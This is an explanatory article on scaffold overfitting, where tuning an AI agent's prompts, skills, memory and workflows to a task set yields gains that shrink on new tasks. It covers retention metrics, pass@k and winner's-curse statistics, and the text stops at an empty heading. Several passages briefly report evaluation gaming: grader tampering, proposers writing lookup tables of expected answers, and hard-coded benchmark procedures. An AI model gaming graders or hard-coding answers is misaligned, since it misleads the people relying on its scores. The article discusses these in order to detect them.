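# Scaffold overfitting: when tuning an agent's prompts, memory and workflows to an evaluation set fails on new tasks

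## How an agent's scaffold is tuned against a set of tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, together with the software that makes those steps possible. The model alone only turns text into text. To repair a program or total a column of figures, it also needs instructions, a way to open files, a record of what it has tried, and a program that decides when to call it again. Together these make up the scaffold, which many papers call the "harness". Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) define the harness in *Harness-Delta Attribution* as the components other than the weights that govern how the model handles a task.

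Developers can improve a scaffold without retraining the model inside it. They run the agent on a fixed set of tasks, look at what went wrong, change a prompt or a tool, and keep the change if the score rises. Automatic optimisers now follow the same process. Scaffold overfitting occurs when part of the improvement disappears on tasks that were not used for tuning.

### The parts of a scaffold

One example is a small agent that answers questions about a company's expense workbooks, such as how much the Lyon office spent on travel in March. Its prompt is the fixed text at the start of every task, here an instruction to use only the workbook and answer with one figure in euros. A skill is a longer document that explains how to do one kind of job. This agent has a skill for totalling a column, which includes a warning about hidden rows. Tools are functions the model can call, each with a short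 description for the model to read. This agent has one tool that lists the sheets, one that returns a block of cells and one that runs Python.

Memory is text kept from one task to the next, such as a note that the Lyon workbooks store dates as text. The workflow fixes the order of the model calls, for example first to find the right columns, then to compute the figure, then to check it. The control code is an ordinary program that feeds tool results back to the model, trims old messages when the context grows too long, and stops the run after twenty steps. The executor is the model itself, whose weights nobody changes.

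The boundaries between these parts are loose. A rule such as "skip the subtotal rows" could go in the prompt, the skill, memory, or the code of the tool that returns cells, and the agent's answers might be the same. The word "harness" is also used loosely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" for infrastructure that is separate from the agent and measures it by running the tasks and recording every step.

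### What the optimisers may edit

An automatic optimiser uses a second model, the proposer, in place of the developer. The proposer reads the records of past attempts and writes changes to the scaffold. Each resulting version of the scaffold is called a candidate. Optimisers differ considerably in how much of the scaffold the proposer can change.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tunes only prompts. Its proposer rewrites one prompt at a time and leaves the control flow and weights unchanged. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a single skill document by making a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements at each step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) accumulates context instead. Its system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each with counters for how often it helped or harmed. A generator attempts tasks, a reflector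 draws lessons from them, and a curator adds those lessons to the playbook.

Other systems search over workflows. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a workflow as model calls connected by code, and uses tree search to try changes to the prompts and connections. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) use a "meta agent" to write entire new agents in Python, building on an archive of earlier designs.

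Two systems from 2026 have the widest scope. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent edit the entire scaffold program and search the source code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the scaffold into seven kinds of file (system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory). Its proposer must submit each edit with a prediction of which tasks the edit will fix and which it may break.

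A wide editing space gives the proposer more places to put details specific to one task. Lee and colleagues still expect code to limit this, because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded solutions. But this is only a tendency of current models, and Ding and colleagues found an exception, a Meta-Harness candidate built around a hard-coded lookup table.

### The tuning loop

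*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes the procedure behind ADAS and similar systems as sampling, evaluating and iterating. More detail is useful for the workbook agent, because information about the tasks can get into the scaffold at several points.

The loop begins when the executor attempts a batch of tasks under the current scaffold. One attempt at one task is a run, and each run produces a trace. In SkillOpt the trace contains the messages, tool calls, command outputs, final answer and grader's feedback, plus extras such as a preview of the spreadsheet. The trace file for the Lyon question therefore includes the question, the sheet names and many cell values. At this point the scaffold usually contains none of this information, unless the agent writes its own memory as it works. In its online mode, for example, ACE answers a task with the current context,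 then updates the context from that task before moving to the next.

Then a grader, which is any piece of logic that scores the run, compares the result with what the task required. A bare pass or fail gives away very little about the task. Many graders return more. Agrawal and colleagues pair the score with text, such as a compiler's error message or the criteria an answer failed, and AFlow's logs set each prediction beside the expected output. If the workbook agent's grader does likewise, the correct travel total for Lyon is now among the things the proposer reads. With $r(x)$ for the grade on task $x$, Ding and colleagues write the score of a scaffold $H$ on a task set $X$ as the plain average

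$$S_X(H) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} r(x).$$

How much the proposer then reads varies widely. Lee and colleagues estimate that several earlier text optimisers worked from 100 to 30,000 tokens of context per step (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas a single evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce up to ten million tokens. The proposer reads only part of this, and in their most demanding setting it opened a median of 82 files per iteration. Lin and colleagues put another agent between the evaluation output and the proposer to write a root-cause report for each task and an overview of the whole benchmark.

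What the proposer learns also depends on which traces it sees together. It might learn from one failed run that row 48 of the Lyon workbook is a subtotal, but by comparing four failed runs it might learn that subtotals get counted twice. Yang and colleagues give the proposer failures and successes in small batches because, they write, single traces often produce "anecdotal fixes".

When the proposer writes its change, information about the tasks enters the scaffold. For the workbook agent, it could add "leave out rows whose label begins with Total", "in the Lyon workbook, ignore row 48", or the answer itself. Any of these raises the score on the Lyon question, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

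Real edits often mix general advice with details from the tuning tasks. Agrawal and colleagues print a prompt for writing search queries that GEPA evolved from a one-line starting prompt. Most of it is general advice about looking for what the first search missed, but it also contains a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which presumably came from a training question. Some optimisers have safeguards against this. When SkillOpt merges proposals, it filters out suggestions that fit only one example. Lin and colleagues make the grader and the model settings read-only, which blocks cruder tricks such as switching the grader off.

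Finally, the executor runs again with the new candidate, and the loop keeps or rejects it. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. GEPA first reruns the small batch of tasks that prompted the edit. If the candidate does better there, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set. Lin and colleagues check the prediction made for each edit against the next round's results and revert failed edits file by file. ADAS and Meta-Harness archive every working candidate with its score.

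Even a yes-or-no result gives the optimiser some information about the tasks, because whether a candidate survives depends partly on which tasks were used to score it. SkillOpt gives its proposer slightly more information by later showing it a list of rejected edits and how much each one lowered the score. After the last round, the optimiser returns the candidate with the best score.

A person tuning by hand runs the same loop. Lee and colleagues describe practitioners who inspect failures, adjust heuristics and iterate on a small number of designs, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account. A developer who reads four failed traces, adds a sentence to the prompt and reruns the tasks is doing the proposer's job, and can just as easily write the narrow rule about row 48. A typical Meta-Harness search, however, evaluates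 roughly 60 candidates over 20 iterations, more than most people would have the patience to test by hand.

### Three sets of tasks, and what a score counts

Suppose the company has ten questions with known answers. Questions 1 to 4 are the search set, and the proposer bases its changes on their traces and scores. Questions 5 to 7 are the validation set. Their scores are used to choose which candidates to keep, but the proposer does not see the questions or the traces. Questions 8 to 10 are the test set, which is used only after tuning ends, so it does not affect how candidates are written or chosen.

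Papers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check what the proposer saw. Yang and colleagues follow the scheme closely under the names train, selection and test. Agrawal and colleagues divide their training data into a feedback set and a validation set. They use the validation set to approve candidates, and also use its task-by-task scores to choose which candidate the proposer works on next. AFlow assigns 20% of a dataset to "validation" and 80% to testing, but the validation part is a search set, because AFlow runs a blank workflow on it five times, keeps the problems whose scores vary most, and shows the proposer logs from them. The 20 "validation" questions that Hu and colleagues drew from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, are also a search set, because the scores on them went into the archive that guided the meta agent. A further 60 questions served as the test set.

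Lin and colleagues tuned their scaffold on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and reported their main score on the same 89. They tested for transfer on a different benchmark. Wang and colleagues rightly object to the overlap, because a score on tasks used to tune the scaffold cannot show how well it does on others.

The same model with the same scaffold can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so its score can change between runs. Suppose the company runs its starting scaffold four times on each of the ten questions. The scaffold passes five questions on all four runs, two questions on two runs each, one question on one run, and two questions on none. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run. Here 25 of the 40 runs succeed, so pass@1 is 62.5%.

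Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds. Eight of the ten questions pass at least once in four runs, so pass@4 is 80%, with no change to the agent. For a k smaller than the number of runs, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an unbiased estimate. If $c$ of $n$ runs on a task succeed, the chance that a random choice of $k$ of them includes a success is

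$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and pass@k is the average of this over the tasks. For pass@2 the questions with two successes count 5/6 each and the question with one success counts 1/2, which gives 71.7% overall. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate observed on a task, would give 69.4%; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

They also point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that knows the right answer and picks the best of the k attempts. Automatic tests serve as that oracle in a benchmark, but someone at the company who asks about Lyon's travel costs would get four answers and have no way to tell which is correct.

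Repeated runs also make pass@1 steadier. Lin and colleagues run each task at least twice, and Hu and colleagues repeat each evaluation five times. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to adjust their prompts based on pass rates over batches of evaluations, because single runs are noisy.

### Why tune the scaffold at all

Tuning the scaffold is often the only option. The companies that sell the strongest models seldom let customers change the weights, and Yang and colleagues note that retraining an open model is expensive. A scaffold is text and code that the customer already controls, and changing it can make a large difference. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the scaffold around a fixed model produced a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark. Lin and colleagues observe that a scaffold tuned for one model often does worse on another,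 so the tuning has to be repeated with each new model. They give this as a reason to automate it.

The other attraction is that tuning can begin with little data. According to Agrawal and colleagues, reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on its own successes and failures, typically needs tens of thousands of runs to fit a new task, partly because it reduces each run to a single number. A trace keeps the reasoning, the tool calls and the error message, and a proposer that can already read English and Python can often identify what to fix from a single trace. Someone can notice from four failed questions that the workbook agent counts subtotals twice. Hu and colleagues ran their ARC search on 20 puzzles, each no larger than five squares by five, so the solutions to all 20 would fit in a prompt.

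## What counts as scaffold overfitting

A tuned scaffold that scores 85% on the search set and 50% on new tasks may have overfitted, or the new tasks may be harder. If they are harder, the starting scaffold's score may drop just as far. Telling these cases apart requires scoring both the starting scaffold and the tuned scaffold on both the search set and the new tasks.

### Gains and retention

Write $H_0$ for the starting scaffold, $H$ for the tuned one and, as before, $S_X$ for the average score on a task set $X$. The search gain and the held-out gain, in percentage points, are

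$$G_{\text{search}}(H) = 100\,[S_{\text{search}}(H) - S_{\text{search}}(H_0)],$$

$$G_{\text{test}}(H) = 100\,[S_{\text{test}}(H) - S_{\text{test}}(H_0)].$$

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, call the difference between them retention:

$$\text{Retention}(H) = G_{\text{test}}(H) - G_{\text{search}}(H).$$

They wrote these formulas for skills, with a no-skill agent as the starting point, but the formulas work for any part of a scaffold. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it the excess search-set gain.

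Piao and colleagues count a skill as overfit when its search gain is positive and its retention is negative, and the same rule can serve for whole scaffolds. If tuning raised the search score and retention is zero or more, the whole gain carried over to the new tasks. If retention is negative but the held-out gain is positive, only part of the gain carried over, so an overfit scaffold can still be worth using. A held-out gain of zero means that tuning made no difference on new tasks. If the held-out gain is negative, the tuned scaffold does worse on new tasks than the one the developer started with, and Piao and colleagues call a skill harmful when this happens.

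*HarnessCompass* (2026) tests an optimiser of the same name that tries to block task-specific edits, and its results show mild overfitting. With GPT-5.4 as executor, tuning on 50 coding tasks raised the score on those tasks from 54.0% to 66.0%, and the score on 450 other tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%. The gains are 12.0 and 8.8 points, so retention is −3.2. By the definition this scaffold is overfit, but 3.2 points is less than two tasks on a search set of 50, and most developers would welcome an 8.8-point gain on the other tasks.

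Retention is a difference because a ratio can be misleading when the search gain is small. A scaffold that gained one task in 40 during tuning and three in 40 on the test set would have "retained" 300%. However, a retention of −5 points means losing a small part of a 25-point gain or all of a 5-point one, so it makes sense to report both gains alongside it.

### When the test tasks are harder

Suppose the company from the previous section now tunes its scaffold on 40 questions about its 2024 expense workbooks and tests it on 40 questions about its 2025 workbooks. In 2025, several branches began to record expenses in more than one currency. Before tuning, the scaffold correctly answers 24 of the questions about 2024 and 16 of those about 2025.

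The tuning produces three candidates. Candidate A has one new rule, to leave out subtotal rows. Candidate B has that rule plus a page of notes on individual 2024 workbooks. Candidate C has an instruction to read amounts from column F, which was right in 2024 but is sometimes wrong in 2025.

| Scaffold | Search score | Test score | Test minus search | Search gain | Held-out gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
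| Starting | 60% | 40% | −20 | | | |
| A | 75% | 55% | −20 | +15 | +15 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 50% | −35 | +25 | +10 | −15 |
| C | 80% | 35% | −45 | +20 | −5 | −25 |

Raw scores alone can suggest overfitting where there is none. A's score fell by 20 points, but so did the starting scaffold's, so A kept its full advantage over the starting scaffold. Raw scores can also hide overfitting. If the 2025 questions had been easier, so that the starting scaffold scored 75% on them and B scored 85%, B would have had the same score on both sets, but its retention would still have been −15.

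In real benchmarks, the test tasks can be harder than the training tasks. Piao and colleagues used 40 training and 40 test tasks from SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks. The agent with no skill scored 42.5% on the training tasks and 27.5% on the test tasks. With a skill from an optimiser called Trace2Skill, it scored 55.0% and 37.5%. Harder test tasks account for 15 points of that 17.5-point drop, which leaves a retention of −2.5 points, or one task in 40.

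Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, start from the raw gap instead. They study prompts, and define the generalisation gap as the loss on a shifted set of tasks minus the loss on the training set. Overfitting, in their definition, means that optimisation lowers the training loss while the gap grows. If the loss is one minus the score, the growth of the gap since the starting prompt is

$$[S_{\text{search}}(H) - S_{\text{test}}(H)] - [S_{\text{search}}(H_0) - S_{\text{test}}(H_0)],$$

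which is retention with the sign reversed, as a fraction instead of in points. The two definitions agree as long as one follows the change in the gap. The gap at the end of tuning, taken alone, has the same fault as the raw scores in the table.

Subtracting the starting scaffold's score doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. If that scaffold already passes 38 of 40 test tasks, no candidate can gain more than 5 points. A candidate that gained 15 points on the search set will then show a retention of −10 or worse, however general its rules are. Test tasks far beyond the executor's ability also limit how much a candidate can gain.

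When the sets are small, a single task can also change whether retention is positive or negative. The highest retention in Piao and colleagues' experiments was +3.4 points, on a benchmark of clinical-trial programming tasks. That figure comes from one extra success among 40 training tasks and one among 17 test tasks.

### Neighbouring problems

Several other faults can make a tuned agent's score untrustworthy. Most can leave retention at zero, so a developer who checks only retention will miss them.

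An executor may have been trained on the benchmark. If the company's questions had been on a public website when the model's developer collected its training data, the starting scaffold would do better on those questions than on freshly written ones of equal difficulty, even before any tuning. Because this knowledge is in the model's weights, it raises the scores before and after tuning and largely cancels out of the gain. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, consider overfitting a more serious problem for agents than this contamination, because an agent's developer can program knowledge of the test samples directly into it. They note that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

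Tampering with the scorer is a separate problem. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives the solution away, from grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In scaffold tuning, the sign of tampering is a candidate scaffold whose recorded score rises although its answers are as wrong as before. A person could discover this by marking the answers by hand. If the same grader marks the test set, the false gain appears there too.

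Extra computation produces a real gain, but the developer may credit it to the wrong cause. A tuned workbook agent that answers each question five times and returns the most common figure will probably do better on new questions too, without understanding workbooks any better. Kapoor and colleagues tested a similar approach on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They called a model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, and raised the randomness a little with each attempt. This simple baseline was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, one of which cost over 50 times more to run. A fair comparison gives the starting scaffold the same computation per task as the tuned one.

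Specialisation is harder to separate from overfitting. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP led it in 2024 with a score of 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had hard-coded procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP adds a fixed ending to the site's address. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this made sense for the developers, who wanted to compose procedures for tasks known in advance. But the leaderboard would mislead a company choosing a web agent, because the procedure fails as soon as the site changes its addresses, and an agent that calls dozens of such procedures in one task could fail at any of them. A test for overfitting should therefore use changes that the scaffold's users should expect to meet. An internal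 tool that only ever visits one site does not need to be tested on a different one.

A scaffold can also suit one model and fail with another. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) kept a tuned scaffold and its held-out tasks fixed and changed only the model running it. The scaffold put the model's entire scratchpad back into the context at every turn, with no limit on length. The original model wrote tersely and stayed within its context budget. The replacement wrote more, and at its highest effort setting the agent returned nothing on 99 of 372 tasks. The scaffold's design had depended on the first model's brevity, and testing that model on new tasks could not have revealed this dependence.

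### What can be new about the test tasks

New tasks of the same kind are the smallest step away from the search set. In Piao and colleagues' SpreadsheetBench split, no task appears in both sets, but the same types of operation recur, so a rule about one type can help on both. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of split for bug fixing in Python repositories, with 110 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 108 from a later month for testing.

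A stricter split holds out a whole group of tasks. For their bug-fixing benchmark, Piao and colleagues trained and validated on four code repositories and tested on two others. For a set of clinicians' questions, they tested on medical specialties that the training tasks did not cover. A note about one repository's test framework could still help under the first kind of split but would be useless under this one. Wang, Ge and colleagues added a second test set of 107 newer tasks in five programming languages, with only 20 in Python. That test is demanding, but a loss on it would not show whether the change in language or date was the cause.

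Fu and colleagues point out that a prompt can still work well on held-out samples from its original source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Their example of a narrow rule for counting objects is an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables. Other questions from the same source may well mention tomatoes, and the rule will help with those, but in a task about counting furniture it makes the prompt longer without helping.

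Researchers can also keep every task and change how the benchmark presents it. Zhu and colleagues alter details such as file names, document layout and the order of search results, but keep the question, answer, evidence and scoring rule fixed. They then compare the tuned scaffold's gain over the starting one before and after the change. This can expose a rule that works on every task in a benchmark, including held-out tasks, only because they all share an incidental feature of presentation.

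Moving to a new benchmark changes both the tasks and how they are presented. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tuned scaffolds on one of two secure-coding benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, and tested them on the other. The scaffold from Meta-Harness did worse than the untuned baseline both times, scoring 39.3 against 42.9 on BaxBench and 36.7 against 46.7 on SecRepoBench. These scores are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 30 tasks, in which case the drops would be one task and three tasks.

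Changing the executor model is separate from changing the tasks, and results conflict on whether a scaffold's gains survive it. *SEAGym* (2026) reports swaps between GLM and GPT-5.4, using scaffolds from the optimiser Agentic Harness Engineering. The scaffold tuned with GLM gained 7.3 points with GLM but lost 3.6 with GPT-5.4, and the one tuned with GPT-5.4 gained 5.5 points with GPT-5.4 but lost 7.3 with GLM. Lin and colleagues, who built the optimiser, moved their scaffold to five other model configurations, and all five improved, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. But they measured this on the same 89 tasks they had used for tuning, so a rule that fits only those tasks could help all five. The HarnessCompass experiment avoids this problem by testing on the 450 held-out tasks, where a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 and then frozen raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6%.

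A scaffold can pass at one level of novelty and fail at another. In *SEAGym*, one scaffold run with GPT-5.4 gained 5.5 points on familiar kinds of task but lost 7.5 points on shifted ones. A claim that a scaffold "generalises" or "overfits" is therefore incomplete without the kind of novelty and the model running the scaffold.

### Matching the test to the claim

Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a held-out set appropriate to its level.

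| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task, in unchanging conditions | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task, under changing conditions | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
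| General-purpose | Several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though a stated intention to add a suitable held-out set later counted as a pass. Seven had no held-out set and no sign of plans for one. The authors often had to guess the level because the benchmark's developers had not made it clear. The survey covered the benchmarks of its day, and several of the 2026 experiments above make their own splits. Its levels also cover only tasks, not a change of executor.

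Kapoor and colleagues put the responsibility on benchmark developers, because designing a benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them. Zhu and colleagues argue that the regularities in a benchmark are open-ended, and that people can tell which ones a scaffold exploits only once it is finished. If they are right, careful benchmark design is not enough, and someone also has to test each tuned scaffold.

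### A rule that names the file format

Suppose all 80 of the company's workbooks are exports from the same accounting program. During tuning, the proposer adds this to the prompt: "Amounts are in column F, in thousands of euros." This time every workbook follows that layout. The score rises by 15 points on both the search set and the test set, so retention is zero. It is still unclear whether the agent has become better at reading workbooks or has only been fitted to this collection.

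Learning such a rule can be seen as competence, because any new employee would learn the same thing in the first week. An agent that doesn't know the amounts are in thousands will give answers that are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Zhu and colleagues say that a scaffold is supposed to adapt to the documents, the tools and the way questions are asked, and they don't count a gain as a shortcut if it relies on information needed to solve the task. They even accept writing a multiple-choice answer in the exact form the scorer can read. If a developer banned all such rules, the agent would have to work out the format again on every question, which would take extra work and lead to some mistakes.

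The case for calling this overfitting is that anyone who takes the score as a measure of spreadsheet skill will expect the same gain on other spreadsheets and won't find it. Kapoor and colleagues made this complaint about STeP on the WebArena leaderboard. The rule is also brittle. If the next version of the accounting program moves the amounts to column G, the agent will confidently read the wrong column, while the starting scaffold will still work because it looks for the right heading each time. Held-out questions won't reveal this brittleness if they all come from the same export.

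Under Zhu and colleagues' distinction, the rule has two parts. The task requires the unit, but the column's position may be only a convention of this collection, since the agent could find the same column by its heading. They make the same distinction in a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, where "keep an explicit unit for every operand" is legitimate advice and looking for the unit in its usual place before a table is a shortcut.

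But a position can also be guaranteed. If a tool's specification fixes the name of an output field, a scaffold may rely on that name, whereas the order of an object's fields in JSON (a common text format for data) is usually not guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues concede that a gain that disappears when the format changes does not prove a shortcut until someone has specified what the deployment guarantees.

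On this view, the sentence about column F may or may not be overfitting. If the accounting department has committed to the layout and the agent will never see another company's files, the rule counts as competence. It is overfitting if the same 80 questions are on a public leaderboard for spreadsheet agents, even with a retention of zero. The company can measure how much the score depends on the rule by moving the column without changing its heading or contents, then running both scaffolds again.

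The developer can also keep the rule but load it only where it applies. The optimiser in *Harmony Harness* stores benchmark-specific components apart from general ones and loads only the general ones elsewhere. When tested on the benchmark they were not tuned on, its scaffolds beat the untuned baseline by 14.2 points on BaxBench and 23.3 on SecRepoBench, whereas the Meta-Harness scaffolds had fallen below it. *Harmony Harness* attributes the improvement to this separation, though the two optimisers may well differ in other ways that matter. The workbook agent could similarly have a short file about the accounting program's exports, which it opens only when it recognises one.

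## Why the best score among many candidates is too high

Retention can be negative even when none of a scaffold's rules is specific to the search set. An optimiser scores many candidates and returns the one with the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Statisticians call this inflation selection bias, or the winner's curse. People who compare prompts by hand face the same problem, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains it for researchers who use language models to label texts. If they choose a prompt and measure its accuracy on the same labelled examples, the reported accuracy will tend to be too high, even though the model's weights never change and it can't learn the examples.

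### Twenty equally good candidates

Suppose the company's search set has 50 questions, and the workbook agent solves each with probability 0.6. The proposer writes 20 candidates, and none of them makes any difference, so each candidate also solves each question with probability 0.6. The score of one candidate is the average of 50 passes and failures, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} = 0.069,$$

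or 6.9 points. About two thirds of the candidates will score between 53% and 67%. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the largest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best candidate should therefore score about 73%, which is 13 points above the truth. The optimiser will report a gain of about 13 points, and on new questions the gain will be zero.

Searching through more candidates inflates the best score only slightly more. With 60 candidates, a typical number for Meta-Harness, the expected inflation is 16 points. The number of tasks matters more. With 200 tasks and 20 candidates, the expected inflation is 6.5 points.

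Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula to tuning loops. Suppose the true success rates of the candidates have standard deviation $s$, each score has independent noise with standard error $e$, and both are normal. The score of the best of $K$ candidates then exceeds its true success rate on average by

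$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16). If the true rates of the 20 candidates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will score about 74%. Only 2 of those 14 extra points are real. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, reports the same pattern: the bias is largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and nearly equal options, and it fades when one option is clearly better. Some statistical corrections overshoot when the options are close and make the winner look worse than it is.

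The bias also arises when a loop tries one edit at a time and keeps it if the score rises. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 5 points, and the measured difference from the current scaffold has a standard error of 5 points. The edit will pass about 16% of the time. When it passes, the measured difference is too high by 7.6 points on average, by Hu and Tang's calculation, so the log records a harmful edit as an average gain of 2.6 points.

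### Noise between runs and luck in the draw of tasks

In practice, an agent doesn't have the same chance on every task. Suppose instead that it always solves 20 of the 50 questions, never solves 10, and has an even chance on the other 20. The average is still 60%, but only those last 20 results can vary, so the standard error between runs falls to $\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}/50$, or 4.5 points. The best of 20 equally good candidates should then score about 8 points too high.

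Those 8 points come entirely from noise between runs. If the company reran the winner many times on the same 50 questions, its average would fall back to 60%.

Luck in the draw of tasks is harder to detect. Suppose each candidate gets the same result on a question every time it runs, and each solves 60% of all the questions the company might ask, but a different 60%. One may be good with dates and another with currencies. By chance, the 50 questions in the search set will suit some candidates better than others. If the candidates' strengths are unrelated, the standard error is again 6.9 points and the winner's score is again about 13 points too high. But this time, rerunning the same questions will give the same inflated score, so the error can only be detected with new questions.

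Most scaffolds have some of both. If $p_x$ is a candidate's chance of solving task $x$, the variance of its score on $n$ randomly drawn tasks, with one run each, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{n}.$$

For the agent with 20 uncertain questions, noise between runs contributes 0.10 to the numerator and the draw of tasks contributes 0.14. Running every task four times divides the 0.10 by four but leaves the 0.14 unchanged. The 0.14 does not matter if the same tasks are easy for all candidates, because an easy draw then raises every score, including the starting scaffold's, and cancels out of the gain.

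Hu and Tang found that, in their own loops, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate. All the candidates in a round shared the rest, because they faced the same tasks and were compared with the same current prompt, so this shared noise couldn't favour one over another.

### Selection bias in working loops

Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang held out another 600 items per task. In a preregistered study, loops that used 16 selection items ended with a selection score 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 items,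 the gap was 1 to 5 points.

An inflated score does not necessarily mean a worse prompt. Larger selection sets led to larger held-out gains on the question-classification task, but not on the mathematics problems. But noise lets harmful changes through, and many of the proposed changes were harmful. In the exploratory runs, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

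The inflation also grows more slowly than one might expect when the loop reuses the same set for 20 rounds. With 16 items, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points on average for changes accepted in the first round, but by 5.2 for changes accepted against an already selected instruction. A likely reason is that an instruction chosen partly by luck has a high score, which later candidates must beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but say they haven't isolated it as the cause. In one setting with three repetitions, the final gain was no larger when they drew a new selection set every round.

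They found the same problem in the validation scores of two existing prompt optimisers. With 16 validation items, the gain measured on those items exceeded the held-out gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2. Sixteen items is a very small validation set, and the study covers prompts rather than whole scaffolds.

### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

An expected inflation of 13 points is an average, and a particular search can do worse. A developer may prefer a limit that holds for 95% of searches. For one candidate chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit: the probability that its score on $n$ independently drawn tasks misses its true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $K$ candidates, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this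 total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 candidates, 50 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.26. With 95% probability, all 20 scores, including the best one, are within 26 points of their true success rates. The figure is twice the expected inflation because it covers unlucky searches and holds for any success rates and any similarity between the candidates. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,340 tasks.

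The bound holds only if the list of candidates is fixed before any are scored. Suppose the 50 questions have yes-or-no answers, and the proposer sees only scores. It writes 400 candidates that answer by arbitrary rules, each no better than tossing a coin. It reverses the answers of every candidate that scored below 50%, then builds one more candidate that gives the majority answer of the 400. After the reversals, the 400 candidates average about 56% on these particular questions, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The final candidate will score about 99% on the search set and 50% on new questions, a gap of about 49 points. The bound for 401 candidates fixed in advance is 31 points.

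A proposer that reads traces of earlier attempts needs far fewer attempts to reach a score that is too high. If the grader prints the expected answers in those traces, the proposer's second candidate can be a lookup table of those answers.

A validation set leaks much less information, because the proposer learns only whether the loop kept each candidate. But the proposer's next candidate can depend on those yes-or-no results, so over 20 of them it could have written any of about a million candidates. If its behaviour is otherwise fixed, the formula still works with $K$ set to a million, which raises the bound on 50 tasks from 26 points to 42.

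In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BudgetAPO, an optimiser that scores all its candidate prompts on the same 10 to 30 tasks. They prove a bound on how often such a comparison rejects the better of two prompts. The bound applies only to a pair chosen before the tasks are drawn, so they rely on held-out tests for the search as a whole.

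### Counting descriptions instead of candidates

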